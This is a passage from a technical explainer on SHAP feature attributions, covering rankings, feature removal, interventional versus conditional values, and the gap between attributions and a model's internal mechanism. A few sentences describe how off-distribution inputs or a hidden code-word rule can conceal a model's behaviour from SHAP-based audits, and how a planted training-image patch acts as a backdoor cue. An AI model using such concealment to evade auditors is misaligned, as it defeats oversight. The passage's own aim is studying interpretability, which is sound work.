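| Mean | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 95th percentile | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of the signed values | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Maximum | 3.96 | 0.20 |

SHAP's notebooks suggest sorting by the maximum to find rare effects. In the income data, age has the largest mean, but capital gain has the largest maximum. Since a single outlier can determine the maximum, the notebook on scatter plots suggests the 95th percentile as a more robust alternative, which also ranks capital gain first. But the 95th percentile cannot detect an effect that occurs in fewer than 5% of cases, and it does worse than the mean for the attachment. *InstaSHAP* proposes the variance of the SHAP values, which is the square of the standard deviation in the table.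 The variance ranks the attachment first and uses all the cases, so it is a sensible second column in a report.

The mortality model had many rare effects of this kind. Blood protein had a short bar, but its strip in the beeswarm plot had a long tail of red dots on the right, meaning that very high values greatly increased the predicted risk for a few people. Such tails always pointed right. Lundberg and colleagues explain that abnormal test results can be a sign of many ways to die early, but few ways to live unusually long.

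A rare effect can go unnoticed in a beeswarm plot. The plot sorts features by mean absolute SHAP value, so a rare feature may not be among the ten it shows. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that the dots of a small patient group can also disappear among those of the majority, and advises against the plot when such groups matter clinically. Plotting the group's SHAP values separately solves this if someone already knows which group to look for.

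### Importance without a direction

A ranking by mean absolute SHAP does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, so some researchers also report a correlation. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), for example, measures direction by the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values. This works if the score mostly rises or mostly falls with the feature, but an important feature may have no overall direction.

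Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove this with a short example. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, let X₁ be symmetric around 0, and let the model be

$$f = \alpha\,(X_1^2-1)+c\,X_2.$$

The features don't interact, so each SHAP value is the feature's own term. If both features are normally distributed and α = c = 1, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.97 for X₁ and 0.80 for X₂, so X₁ ranks first. But the best linear fit to the model's output has a slope of 0 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, because the output rises equally on both sides of X₁ = 0. Time of day would be a feature like X₁ in a phishing classifier that gave higher scores to emails sent long before or long after noon.

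Interactions can also make a feature affect the score without consistently raising or lowering it. Suppose the score is 2 if an email has exactly one of the two phishing features and 0 otherwise. Each feature then has a SHAP value of 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5. But the link feature's SHAP values average zero both for emails with links and for emails without them.

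Kim and colleagues propose reporting a regression table instead of a ranking alone. They select the features with the largest mean absolute SHAP values, standardise them, and fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output from them. The table gives each feature's coefficient and confidence interval, and the share of the output's variation that the regression explains. The coefficients describe the fitted model, not causes in the world.

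In a simulation with known effects, about 56% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction. Kim and colleagues then trained random forests on seven real regression datasets. On data about bicycle rentals, the confidence interval included zero for 36% of the selected features, and the linear regression explained only 40% of the variation. On two other datasets, every selected feature had a clear sign. All these models predict quantities rather than classes, but the same argument applies to classifiers because log-odds are also a quantity.

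A clear sign can still be misleading. In one of those two datasets, on aircraft wing noise, every selected feature had a clear sign, but the regression explained only 64% of the variation. With enough cases, even a slight tilt in a U-shaped effect gives the coefficient a confidence interval that excludes zero. A dependence plot is the easiest way to check whether a positive coefficient reflects a steady rise.

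### Discarding features with small values

Some researchers use rankings to remove features. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts how well a language model will perform after further training, started with 57 candidate features. After a preliminary filter, it kept those with a large mean absolute SHAP value and an effect in the direction theory predicts, which left 24. A feature with a U-shaped effect could fail the direction requirement even if the model relied on it. Because the features were selected partly for agreeing with theory, the final model's agreement with theory is no longer evidence for the model.

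*MinShap* (2026) notes that removing features below a threshold generally has no statistical guarantee. Sarpong and Commey also treat feature selection as a separate modelling decision, citing counterexamples in which Shapley's axioms do not lead to a suitable set of features.

With interventional SHAP, a feature is not necessarily safe to remove even if its mean absolute SHAP value is exactly zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show this in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* by constructing a two-feature model whose data all lie on a ring. One feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, although the model's output there depends on it. The SHAP calculation also uses the model's outputs at off-distribution inputs, away from the ring, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose those outputs so that the feature's contributions cancel.

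A grid of nine inputs shows how this works. The two features, u and w, can each be −1, 0 or 1, and the numbers are the model's scores. Only the four combinations in bold occur in the data, and they occur equally often.

| | w = −1 | w = 0 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | −3 | **1** | −3 |
| u = 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| u = −1 | 3 | **−1** | 3 |

In the real data, the score always equals u. The case u = 1, w = 0 therefore scores 1, and the base value is 0. If only u is known, w is 0 in half of the background rows, which gives a score of 1, and −1 or 1 in the other half, where the score averages −3. The expected score is then (1 − 3)/2 = −1. If only w is known, the scores for the different values of u average 0. Learning u lowers the expected score by 1 if u comes first and raises it by 1 if u comes second. These changes average to 0, so u gets a SHAP value of 0 and w gets 1.

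The other three cases also give u a SHAP value of 0. A global ranking would put u last, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0, and anyone who removed it would lose the only feature needed to compute the real scores. The variance check from *InstaSHAP* would not help either, because the variance of u's SHAP values is 0.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed these examples with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, which works here because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. They required the SHAP values to be zero on the data and made the output depend on the feature as strongly as possible. Nothing in training favours exact cancellation, and the examples do not show how often trained classifiers come close to it. The examples do rule out any general guarantee based only on SHAP values at real data points. Deliberate concealment is also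 possible, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work that used off-distribution inputs to make an unfair algorithm appear fair.

The remedy is to compute SHAP values over the extended support, which contains every combination of the values that the features take separately, including combinations absent from the data. In the example, the extended support is all nine cells. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support exactly when the model's output there can be computed without that feature. For the original phishing classifier, all four combinations occur in the data, so checking this condition requires no additional inputs.

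The analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, uses the shuffled table both as the background and as the cases to explain, and averages the absolute SHAP values. This requires no change to the SHAP software. In the nine-cell example with many rows, u and w both have a mean absolute SHAP of 0.5 after shuffling, so nobody would discard u. But w gets the same value even though w isn't needed for the real scores. After shuffling, a value of zero is a good reason to discard a feature, but a large value doesn't show that the feature matters for real data.

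SHAP values are rarely exactly zero in practice, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a bound for small ones. Suppose a model with d features has outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the extended distribution is at most ε. Then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, even if its estimates are far from the true SHAP values.

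The bound is too loose for many practical decisions. With ten features and ε = 0.001, it allows a mean squared error of 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 would require a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.0001. The bound also applies only to the average error over the shuffled data. If two continuous features are always equal, the real cases lie on a line that makes up a negligible part of the shuffled data, so the average error can be small even when the error on real cases is large.

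Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features. In their review of scientific papers, they also found that researchers rarely use SHAP values to remove features and more often use them to choose which features to study further. In one study of wastewater treatment, researchers selected the top four of 32 features for closer analysis. A misleading ranking can still lead researchers to study the wrong features, but they can examine the others later because those remain in the model.

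## Why SHAP describes a classifier's outputs and not its internal workings

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee wrote that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but that a complex model needs a simpler one to explain it. They call this simpler model an explanation model and define it as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". It approximates the classifier's scores, with some error, and even a perfect approximation would not show how the classifier computes them. Readers can easily mistake SHAP values for a record of that computation because the values for a prediction add up to the difference between the classifier's score and the base value.

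### The explanation model and its errors

SHAP's explanation model is a sum with one term per feature:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z_i.$$

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is missing, and φ₀ is the base value. The table compares this sum with the coalition values it approximates for the phishing email with a = b = 1, assuming independent features.

| Known features | Coalition value | Explanation model | Error |
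|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Link | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The interaction causes both errors. It adds 0.5 only when both features are known, but a sum with one term per feature has to include half of that in each feature's term, even in coalitions where the other feature is missing. With ten features, the sum reduces 1,024 coalition values to 11 numbers, and it can reproduce all the values only if the features don't interact.

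Each explanation model also applies to only one email. Setting the link's z to 0 means that the link's value is unknown, not that the email has no link, so the model above doesn't predict the classifier's output for the same email without its link. Explaining all four kinds of email takes four explanation models, although the classifier applies one rule to all of them.

Liu and colleagues criticise SHAP for merging a feature's own effect with its interactions. In one of their examples, the expected score is 5 with no features known, 10 with only the first known, 3 with only the second known, and 12 with both known. On its own, the second feature lowers the score by 2, and the two features together add 4 beyond their separate effects. SHAP splits those 4 units equally between the features, so the second feature's SHAP value is −2 + 2 = 0. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting a full decomposition,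 with a separate term for every subset of features.

SHAP interaction values partly show how features combine to produce a score. For the phishing email, the main effects and interaction values from the section on summary plots are enough to recover all four coalition values. With three features, they may not be enough. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to the score only if an email has an unknown sender, a link and an attachment, and the background is a single email with none of them. For an email with all three, no feature changes the score until the other two are known. The three SHAP values are 1/3 each, and each feature has an interaction value of 1/4 with each of the others, which leaves it a main effect of 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The main effects suggest that each feature alone lowers the score, when it has no effect alone. A separate term for the three-way interaction removes the error, but a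 decomposition with a term for every subset has as many terms as there are coalitions, so it is no simpler than a list of the coalition values.

### Equal outputs give equal SHAP values

Suppose two classifiers return the same score for every possible input. They then give the same score to every mixture of the explained input and a background row, so their interventional coalition values are equal. Their conditional coalition values are also equal, because these are averages of the same scores. Shapley's formula uses only the coalition values, so the two classifiers have the same SHAP values for every input, no matter how differently they compute their scores.

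*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* states the same result and gives examples of what the calculation does not use, such as the weights of a neural network or the proportion of training rows that took each branch of a tree.

Two classifiers are guaranteed to have the same interventional SHAP values only if they give equal scores on every mixture, including off-distribution inputs. For conditional SHAP, equal scores on inputs that occur in the data are enough. Two classifiers that agree on all real emails therefore have the same conditional values but can have different interventional values, as the classifiers with two redundant link columns did.

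The phishing score shows how different the computations can be. A formula or a decision tree can produce it, and so can a lookup table with four entries. A small neural network can do it with two hidden units:

$$f = -1 + h_1 + 2h_2,\qquad h_1=\max(0,\,a),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,a+b-1).$$

Another network needs only one:

$$f = -1 + h,\qquad h=\max(0,\,3a+2b-2).$$

| Program | Steps for the email with a = b = 1 |
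|---|---|
| Formula | Multiply a by b, double the product, add a and subtract 1 |
| Tree | Test the sender, test the link, return 2 |
| Lookup table | Read the entry for (1, 1) |
| Network with two hidden units | The units output 1 and 1; compute −1 + 1 + 2 |
| Network with one hidden unit | The unit outputs 3; subtract 1 |

In the first network, one unit responds to the sender alone and the other to the combination of sender and link. The second network has no unit for the sender alone. All five programs have SHAP values of 1.25 and 0.75 for this email. More background data or a more accurate estimator would not distinguish the programs, because their exact SHAP values are identical.

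The proof covers exact SHAP values, but some programs that estimate them make errors that depend on the network's structure. Deep SHAP is one example. If the only background row is the email without a link from a known sender, the exact values are 2 for the sender and 1 for the link. Deep SHAP gets these right for the network with two hidden units. In the other network, the hidden unit's input rises by 5, from −2 to 3, while its output rises by 3, from 0 to 3. Deep SHAP multiplies each feature's contribution to the input's rise by 3/5, which gives 1.8 for the sender and 1.2 for the link. The results for the two networks differ because of Deep SHAP's approximation, so the difference doesn't show how either network works.

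### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

Path-dependent TreeSHAP is a more serious exception, because its results depend on the tree even when the calculation is exact. Suppose the phishing features agree in 80% of emails: 40% have both, 40% have neither, and 10% have each of the two mixed combinations. The base value is then 0.3. A tree can compute the score by testing the sender first or by testing the link first, and both trees give every email the same score. For the email with a = b = 1, the results are:

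| Method | Value with only the sender known | Value with only the link known | SHAP value of sender | SHAP value of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Path-dependent, sender tested first | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Path-dependent, link tested first | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 1.05 |

The two trees give different results because the method weights the branches of each test using only the training rows that reached that test. If the tree tests the sender first, the weights for the link test come from emails from unknown senders, 80% of which contain a link, so the value with only the sender known is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If the tree tests the link first, the weights come from all the training emails, half of which contain a link, so the value is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Swapping the tests reverses the ranking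 of the two features without changing the score of any email.

Liu and colleagues use a pair of trees like this to prove that the path-dependent method is inconsistent. Both trees compute a function that returns 10 if two features are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. The base value is 7, and the function returns 10 for the case they explain. The first feature gets 4.25 in the tree that tests it first and −1.25 in the other, so the sign of its attribution depends on the tree. Interventional SHAP gives it 1.5 in both trees.

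Although training produces only one tree, another tree with the same outputs is still relevant if training could almost as easily have produced it. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* gives an example of two such trees, with two features that range over a square. Both trees give a score of 2.03 in the bottom half, 1 in the top left quarter and 2 in the top right quarter. One tree splits top from bottom first, and the other splits left from right first. The distribution of the data makes these first splits nearly equal on the usual criteria for growing trees, so a slightly different sample could change which one is chosen.

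Working through the example for cases in the top left quarter (27% of the data) gives the horizontal and vertical features path-dependent values of −0.49 and −0.25 with the first tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 with the second. The interventional values are −0.395 and −0.345 with both trees. The feature at the top of the tree has the smaller attribution in absolute terms here, but the larger one in the phishing trees. Path-dependent values therefore depend on the order of the tests, but readers can't reliably infer that order from them.

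The problem also affects ordinary data. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost models on benchmark datasets and measured the importance of main effects and interactions in two ways, once with path-dependent weights and once with their own algorithm, which uses all the background data. The path-dependent results were off by more than 30% on 33 of 96 datasets. Their own algorithm, when given only 100 background rows, was off by that much on 9. The choice of weights therefore makes a practical difference, but we can't tell from these figures how often a differently built tree would reverse a ranking, because the study did not compare pairs of equivalent trees.

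The two algorithms' results suggested different interpretations of a model of the census income data. With the algorithm that used all the background data, being of prime working age had a slightly positive interaction with being a husband and an interaction near or slightly below zero with being a wife. With the path-dependent algorithm, both interactions were zero.

### Evidence about the computation

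For a single tree, the most direct evidence about the mechanism is the list of tests that an input went through. An attribution method by Saabas, older than TreeSHAP, gives credit only to features on this path. It records how the average score of the training rows changes from one test to the next. In the tree that tests the sender first, the average goes from 0.3 to 1.6 and then to 2, so the sender gets 1.3 and the link 0.4. In the tree that tests the link first, it goes from 0.3 to 1.4 and then to 2, so the link gets 1.1 and the sender 0.6. As a measure of the features' effect on the output, these numbers have the same fault as the path-dependent ones. As a description of one tree's computation, they are accurate. An ensemble may contain hundreds of trees, however, and adding up the credits hides the separate paths again. (Counts of splits, another way to condense them, come up again in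 the comparison of importance measures.)

Neural networks have no such list, and their weights and activations rarely have obvious meanings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's computation from them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the term for work on "the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization", meaning how a network produces its answers on new inputs.

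The size of a network's internal numbers is often not enough to tell how much they affect its output. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, compared the average size of a neuron's weights with its contribution to accuracy in networks that classify handwritten digits. In networks with about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task required, the correlation was close to zero. It was high when training penalised large weights, especially with a penalty that pushes many of them to zero. Attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token, have a similar problem. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which very different attention weights produced the same or nearly the same predictions.

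Stronger evidence comes from changing an activation and observing the effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual method, activation patching, in which researchers run the network on two inputs that lead to different behaviour, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how much the output changes.

Copying hidden-unit values from one input to another distinguishes the two phishing networks, even though their SHAP values are the same for every email. Suppose the first input is the email with a = b = 1, which scores 2, and the second is an email with a link from a known sender, which scores −1. In the network with two hidden units, the second email sets both units to 0. Copying only the first unit's value into the first email's computation changes the score from 2 to −1 + 0 + 2 = 1, a score that no email receives. Copying only the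 second unit's value changes it to 0. In the other network, copying the value of its only hidden unit changes the score to −1.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies such pairs more formally. It compares a network with feedback connections to a chain without any, both built from noisy units. Once the input has had time to affect the output, both networks produce every output with exactly the same probability, so no number of input-output trials can distinguish them. Recording one interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four.

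He and colleagues then looked for differences that arise in training. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, to report whether a sequence of bits contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which hidden units encoded the answer, they replaced the activations of a set of units with those from a different sequence, let the network continue, and checked whether it gave the answer for that other sequence. The smallest set they found that succeeded more than 90% of the time contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

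SHAP values of the final yes/no answer would not reveal this difference if the networks classify every sequence correctly. With ten bits and all sequences equally common, an odd and an even count are still equally likely after nine bits are known. Only the last bit revealed changes the expected answer, and each bit comes last in a tenth of the random orders. If an odd count is coded as 1 and an even count as 0, each bit in an odd sequence gets a tenth of the rise from 0.5 to 1, a SHAP value of 0.05, whether the network uses two hidden units to track the count or four.

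The results were similar in language models. He and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random training seed. All six models chose the right one of two names to complete a sentence between 98.9% and 99.8% of the time. Each model has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer, while the other five models needed two each. The result shows only that nearly equal accuracy can come from different internal components, because these models, unlike the phishing networks, don't compute exactly the same function.

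The counts also depend on the success threshold. When He and colleagues required 95% success, models that differed only in their seed needed either two or three heads. One model's count rose from two to three and fell back to two in the second half of training. A small internal change can alter the count by moving a set of heads from 94% success to 96%, so the measured success rates are better evidence than the count alone.

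### Attribution applied to internal units

Patching takes a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a large network. Shapley's formula also works with hidden units as the players instead of features. The value of a coalition is then the output when the other units are switched off. For the phishing email, the two hidden units of the first network get 1 and 2, and the single unit of the other network gets 3. These values do depend on the mechanism, because switching off a unit intervenes inside the network.

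Dixit and colleagues tested such values on trained networks with 200 hidden neurons by removing the 40 that contributed most to accuracy. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without one, because the contributions were spread over more neurons. Removing the other 160 neurons instead had no effect on the penalised networks and slightly reduced the accuracy of the others.

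They also applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks called experts, only some of which process any given token. The model solved about 65% of a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered its accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one of the most important experts. Removing the 40 that contributed most reduced accuracy to zero.

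These tests are good evidence that the values identify components the model needs, but they don't show what those components compute. An expert that adds numbers could have the same value as one that passes on the output of an earlier layer. Shapley's formula also divides interactions between units as it does between features, so two units that can replace each other share the credit.

Some studies apply SHAP to measurements of a model's internals, but the SHAP values explain a second model trained on those measurements. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses properties of a language model's attention heads to train a logistic regression that predicts whether the model's answers are correct, then computes SHAP values for the regression. A head with a large value helps the regression predict correct answers, but it does not necessarily help the language model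 produce them.

Testing an attribution with an intervention avoids this mistake. The experiments in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) used average SHAP values to choose attention heads, set those heads to zero, and measured the change in the number of correct answers. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses another attribution method as a "hypothesis generator" for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects, then confirms each candidate by intervening on it.

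The choice of attribution method also matters inside a network. Integrated Gradients originally applied only to inputs. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), one extension moves the inputs gradually from a reference to their real values and adds up the part of the gradient that passes through a given unit. Another moves the unit itself, as if it were an input. Two papers can therefore report different quantities for the same neuron under the name Integrated Gradients.

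Even a complete map of internal attributions doesn't fully describe a model's mechanism. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents such maps for a language model and notes that nobody could calculate the model's output from them. They show how strongly one component influenced another, but not the function that connects the two. The strengths shown can also be wrong. If an attention head already puts almost all its weight on one token, small changes to its input barely affect it, so a gradient-based method underestimates the effect of removing the component that feeds it.

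A more demanding test is to plant a known behaviour and see whether the method finds it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports such a test, using a method other than SHAP that traces predictions back to regions of the training images. The researchers added a small patch to some of the dog pictures in the training data, then put the same patch on pictures of ships. As the share of dog pictures with the patch increased, the network mistook patched ships for dogs more often, and the method highlighted the patch more. This confirms that attribution can locate a planted cue in an image, but it doesn't test whether attribution can show how the network processes the cue.

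*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) comes closer to testing mechanism. It describes a method that splits a network's weights into simple components, and tries it on toy networks whose mechanisms are known in advance. One of these networks represents more features than it has neurons, and the method recovered the component responsible for each feature. SHAP could not distinguish such networks from others with the same outputs, because its values for them would be equal.

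### Users who only need the outputs

Many people who ask for an explanation don't need to know how the classifier works internally, so it is an advantage for them that SHAP values don't depend on this. For example, US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. If a bank replaces a set of decision trees with a lookup table that returns the same scores, every applicant gets the same decision and should be given the same reasons. Interventional and conditional SHAP guarantee the same reasons as long as the data stay the same. With path-dependent TreeSHAP, the main reason could change just because a programmer reordered the tests in the trees.

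SHAP can also help people who want to know the mechanism decide where to look. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying how models work internally, classes SHAP as "input-level evidence" that complements methods for studying internal components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, suggests using attribution to find the relevant inputs and then removing them to test their effect.

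The defence is weaker when the user cares about inputs on which SHAP never runs the classifier. Suppose somebody has added a rule to the phishing filter that delivers any email containing a secret code word. If the word appears neither in the emails being explained nor in the background data, no mixture of them contains it, so the rule does not change the SHAP values. Someone reading the filter's code could spot the rule at once, though a similar rule spread over the weights of a neural network would be much harder to find.

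Repairing a classifier also requires knowing how it works internally. Suppose an engineer wants the phishing score to ignore links but still respond to unknown senders. In the network with two hidden units, the engineer can delete the second unit, which leaves the score −1 + a, and this depends only on whether the sender is unknown. In the network with one hidden unit, deleting that unit leaves a score of −1 for every email, so the engineer would have to change the weights instead.

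## How correlated features shift credit

Adding a redundant column to a dataset can change SHAP values even if the classifier doesn't use the column. Conditional SHAP predicts missing features from the known ones. For the phishing email, it gives credit to an unused column and reverses the order of the two columns that the classifier uses.

### A copied column

Suppose the phishing data gain a third column, c, that always equals a. The classifier ignores c, so the score is still −1 + a + 2ab. As in the original example, half of all emails come from unknown senders and half contain a link, independently of the sender. For the email with a = b = c = 1, the coalition values are:

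| Known columns | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| a and b | 2 | 2 |
| a and c | 1 | 1 |
| b and c | 0.5 | 2 |
| a, b and c | 2 | 2 |

The two rules differ only when c is known and a is not. Interventional SHAP then draws a from all emails, so knowing c makes no difference. Conditional SHAP draws a from emails with c = 1, and all of those have a = 1.

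With Shapley's weights for three features, the conditional values are

$$\phi_a = \tfrac13(1-0)+\tfrac16(2-0.5)+\tfrac16(1-1)+\tfrac13(2-2)=\tfrac{7}{12}\approx 0.58,$$

$$\phi_b = \tfrac13(0.5-0)+\tfrac16(2-1)+\tfrac16(2-1)+\tfrac13(2-1)=\tfrac{5}{6}\approx 0.83.$$

Column c adds the same amount as a to every coalition, so it also gets 0.58, and the three values add up to 2. Under the interventional rule, c never changes the expected score, so it gets 0, and a and b stay at 1.25 and 0.75.

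The link's value rises because the copy makes the link less likely to come first. Revealing the link adds 0.5 if nothing is known about the sender and 1 if the sender is known to be unfamiliar. The link comes first in half of the orders without the copy but only a third with it, so its average contribution with the copy is 0.5/3 + 2/3 = 0.83. If k columns record the same fact about the sender, the link's value is (k + ½)/(k + 1) and the k columns share the rest equally. With ten such columns, the link's value is 0.95 and each sender column's is 0.10. The sender columns' combined value also falls, from 1.25 with one column to 1.05 with ten.

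Treating a and c as one player restores 1.25 for the sender and 0.75 for the link under either rule. Adding the separate conditional values of a and c gives the sender 1.17 instead.

### Emails that cannot exist

Interventional SHAP gives the copy no credit, but it runs the classifier on impossible emails. Half of the eight coalitions contain exactly one of a and c, and half of the background rows have a = c = 0. As a result, a and c differ in a quarter of the filled-in inputs, though they never differ in a real email. These inputs don't affect the attributions here because the classifier ignores c, but they matter when a classifier uses c.

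In every real email, a and c are equal, so the four classifiers in this table give it identical scores. The SHAP values are for the email with a = b = c = 1.

| Score | Interventional a, b, c | Conditional a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| −1 + a + 2ab | 1.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.58, 0.83, 0.58 |
| −1 + c + 2bc | 0, 0.75, 1.25 | 0.58, 0.83, 0.58 |
| The average of the two scores above | 0.625, 0.75, 0.625 | 0.58, 0.83, 0.58 |
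| −1 + a + 2ab + 10(a − c) | 6.25, 0.75, −5 | 0.58, 0.83, 0.58 |

In the last row, the extra term is zero for every real email, yet it dominates the interventional values. An unregularised regression can produce such a classifier. When two columns are equal, the training data can't determine how to divide a weight between them, so the fitted coefficients can be large and cancel each other out.

Whether 6.25 and −5 are good attributions is central to the dispute. They correctly describe a formula whose output would change sharply if the two columns ever differed, but they are useless to someone who wants to understand the scores of real emails. Grouping a and c gives 1.25 and 0.75 for all four classifiers, but this works only because the group is independent of the link. In many datasets, nearly every feature depends on the others, so no small group is independent of the rest.

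### The argument for the interventional rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the interventional approximation in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper was better than the conditional definition it approximated. They consider it a mistake that other researchers tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

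In their main example, the score is x₁, and a second feature, x₂, always equals x₁. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average score is 0.5. When both are 1, the score is 0.5 above average. Conditional SHAP divides this difference equally and gives each feature 0.25, although x₂ has no influence on the score.

This is consistent with the axiom that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing, because the axiom applies to the coalition game and not to the classifier. Under the conditional rule, revealing the second feature changes the expected score, so the feature counts as a contributing player. The axiom therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature the classifier ignores will receive zero credit.

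Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional rule on causal grounds. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers entered into the program. An email's sender may be related to its links in many ways, but an engineer can change the number in column a and leave the other columns alone. The program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To measure the effect of setting some inputs, one should therefore draw the others from their usual joint distribution, without conditioning on the ones that were set. This rule requires no knowledge of how senders and links are related.

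They also tested both rules on linear models whose coefficients they knew. In one set of 1,000 runs, the models had three normally distributed features, one with a coefficient of zero. They took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and the interventional values were much closer to it. That product is exactly the interventional SHAP value of a linear model, so the experiment confirms that the interventional software works but can't show that interventional values are the right ones to compute.

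### The argument for respecting dependence

Janzing and colleagues criticise *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019), among other papers. Aas and colleagues point out that features in real data are rarely independent, and say that KernelSHAP can then give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They keep KernelSHAP's regression but estimate conditional values. One version of their method uses similar training rows when few features are known and assumes a normal distribution when many are.

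In their simplest test, Aas and colleagues used a linear model with three normally distributed features and the same correlation between each pair. The new methods all had lower error than ordinary KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But the researchers measured error as the distance from the exact conditional values, so each side has shown that its own method comes closer to its own definition of a correct attribution.

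A linear score makes the disagreement easy to see. Let f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where all three features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and explain the case in which each equals 1. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ and x₁ is independent of both, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to ρ. The conditional values then become

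$$\phi_1=1,\qquad \phi_2 = 2+\tfrac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3 = 3-\tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

With ρ = 0.8, x₂ gets an attribution of 2.4 and x₃ gets 2.6. An analyst who reports 2 and 3 is correctly reporting the coefficients. The attributions differ from the coefficients because knowing x₂ also provides a good deal of information about x₃.

A stronger objection to the interventional rule is that it can run the classifier on inputs unlike any in the data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem. A classifier's scores for impossible inputs can be erratic, as in the last row of the table above. For a picture of a handwritten digit, the filled-in inputs combine pixels from different pictures and may not look like any digit.

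Frye and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data whose correct explanation they knew. Each of 10,000 points had 20 features. In 99% of the points, all 20 were noisy copies of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. They trained an isolation forest, a set of trees for finding outliers, and it identified every outlier. They counted an explanation as correct only if the first five features had the five largest attributions.

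Interventional SHAP failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional SHAP failed much less often. Interventional SHAP's calculation can create outliers by combining half of one normal point with half of another. This evidence is more persuasive than the two tests on linear models because the standard for judging the attributions came from how the data were made, not from either formula. The test still concerns why a point is unusual in the data, and someone debugging the forest might also want to know how it scores unusual combinations of feature values.

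Conditional values also have a useful meaning when a classifier is very good. Suppose it outputs the true probability of phishing for every combination of features. Averaging that probability over the missing features, given the known ones, yields

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=P(\text{phishing}\mid x_S).$$

This is the best possible prediction from the known features alone. The SHAP values then describe how informative each feature is about the true class. By that standard, the copied column deserves its credit, since a filter with c instead of a would do just as well.

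Frye and colleagues checked this connection on survey data about drug use. A random forest used ten yes/no answers to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained another forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and used the forests' accuracies as coalition values. The resulting importances agreed with the original forest's average conditional SHAP values, but not with its average interventional values. The original forest was 82% accurate, so the connection can hold for classifiers that are far from perfect. However, one dataset with ten features doesn't show how generally it holds.

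Averaged attributions also suggest a problem with the interventional rule. Frye and colleagues averaged each feature's attribution for the true class, which made the averages add up to the classifier's accuracy above a baseline. One of their networks predicted the age of abalone from highly correlated weights and lengths. Under the interventional rule, one measurement got a large negative share, as if the network would be more accurate without it, while no share was negative under the conditional rule. Researchers have also built classifiers that use a feature their SHAP values conceal.

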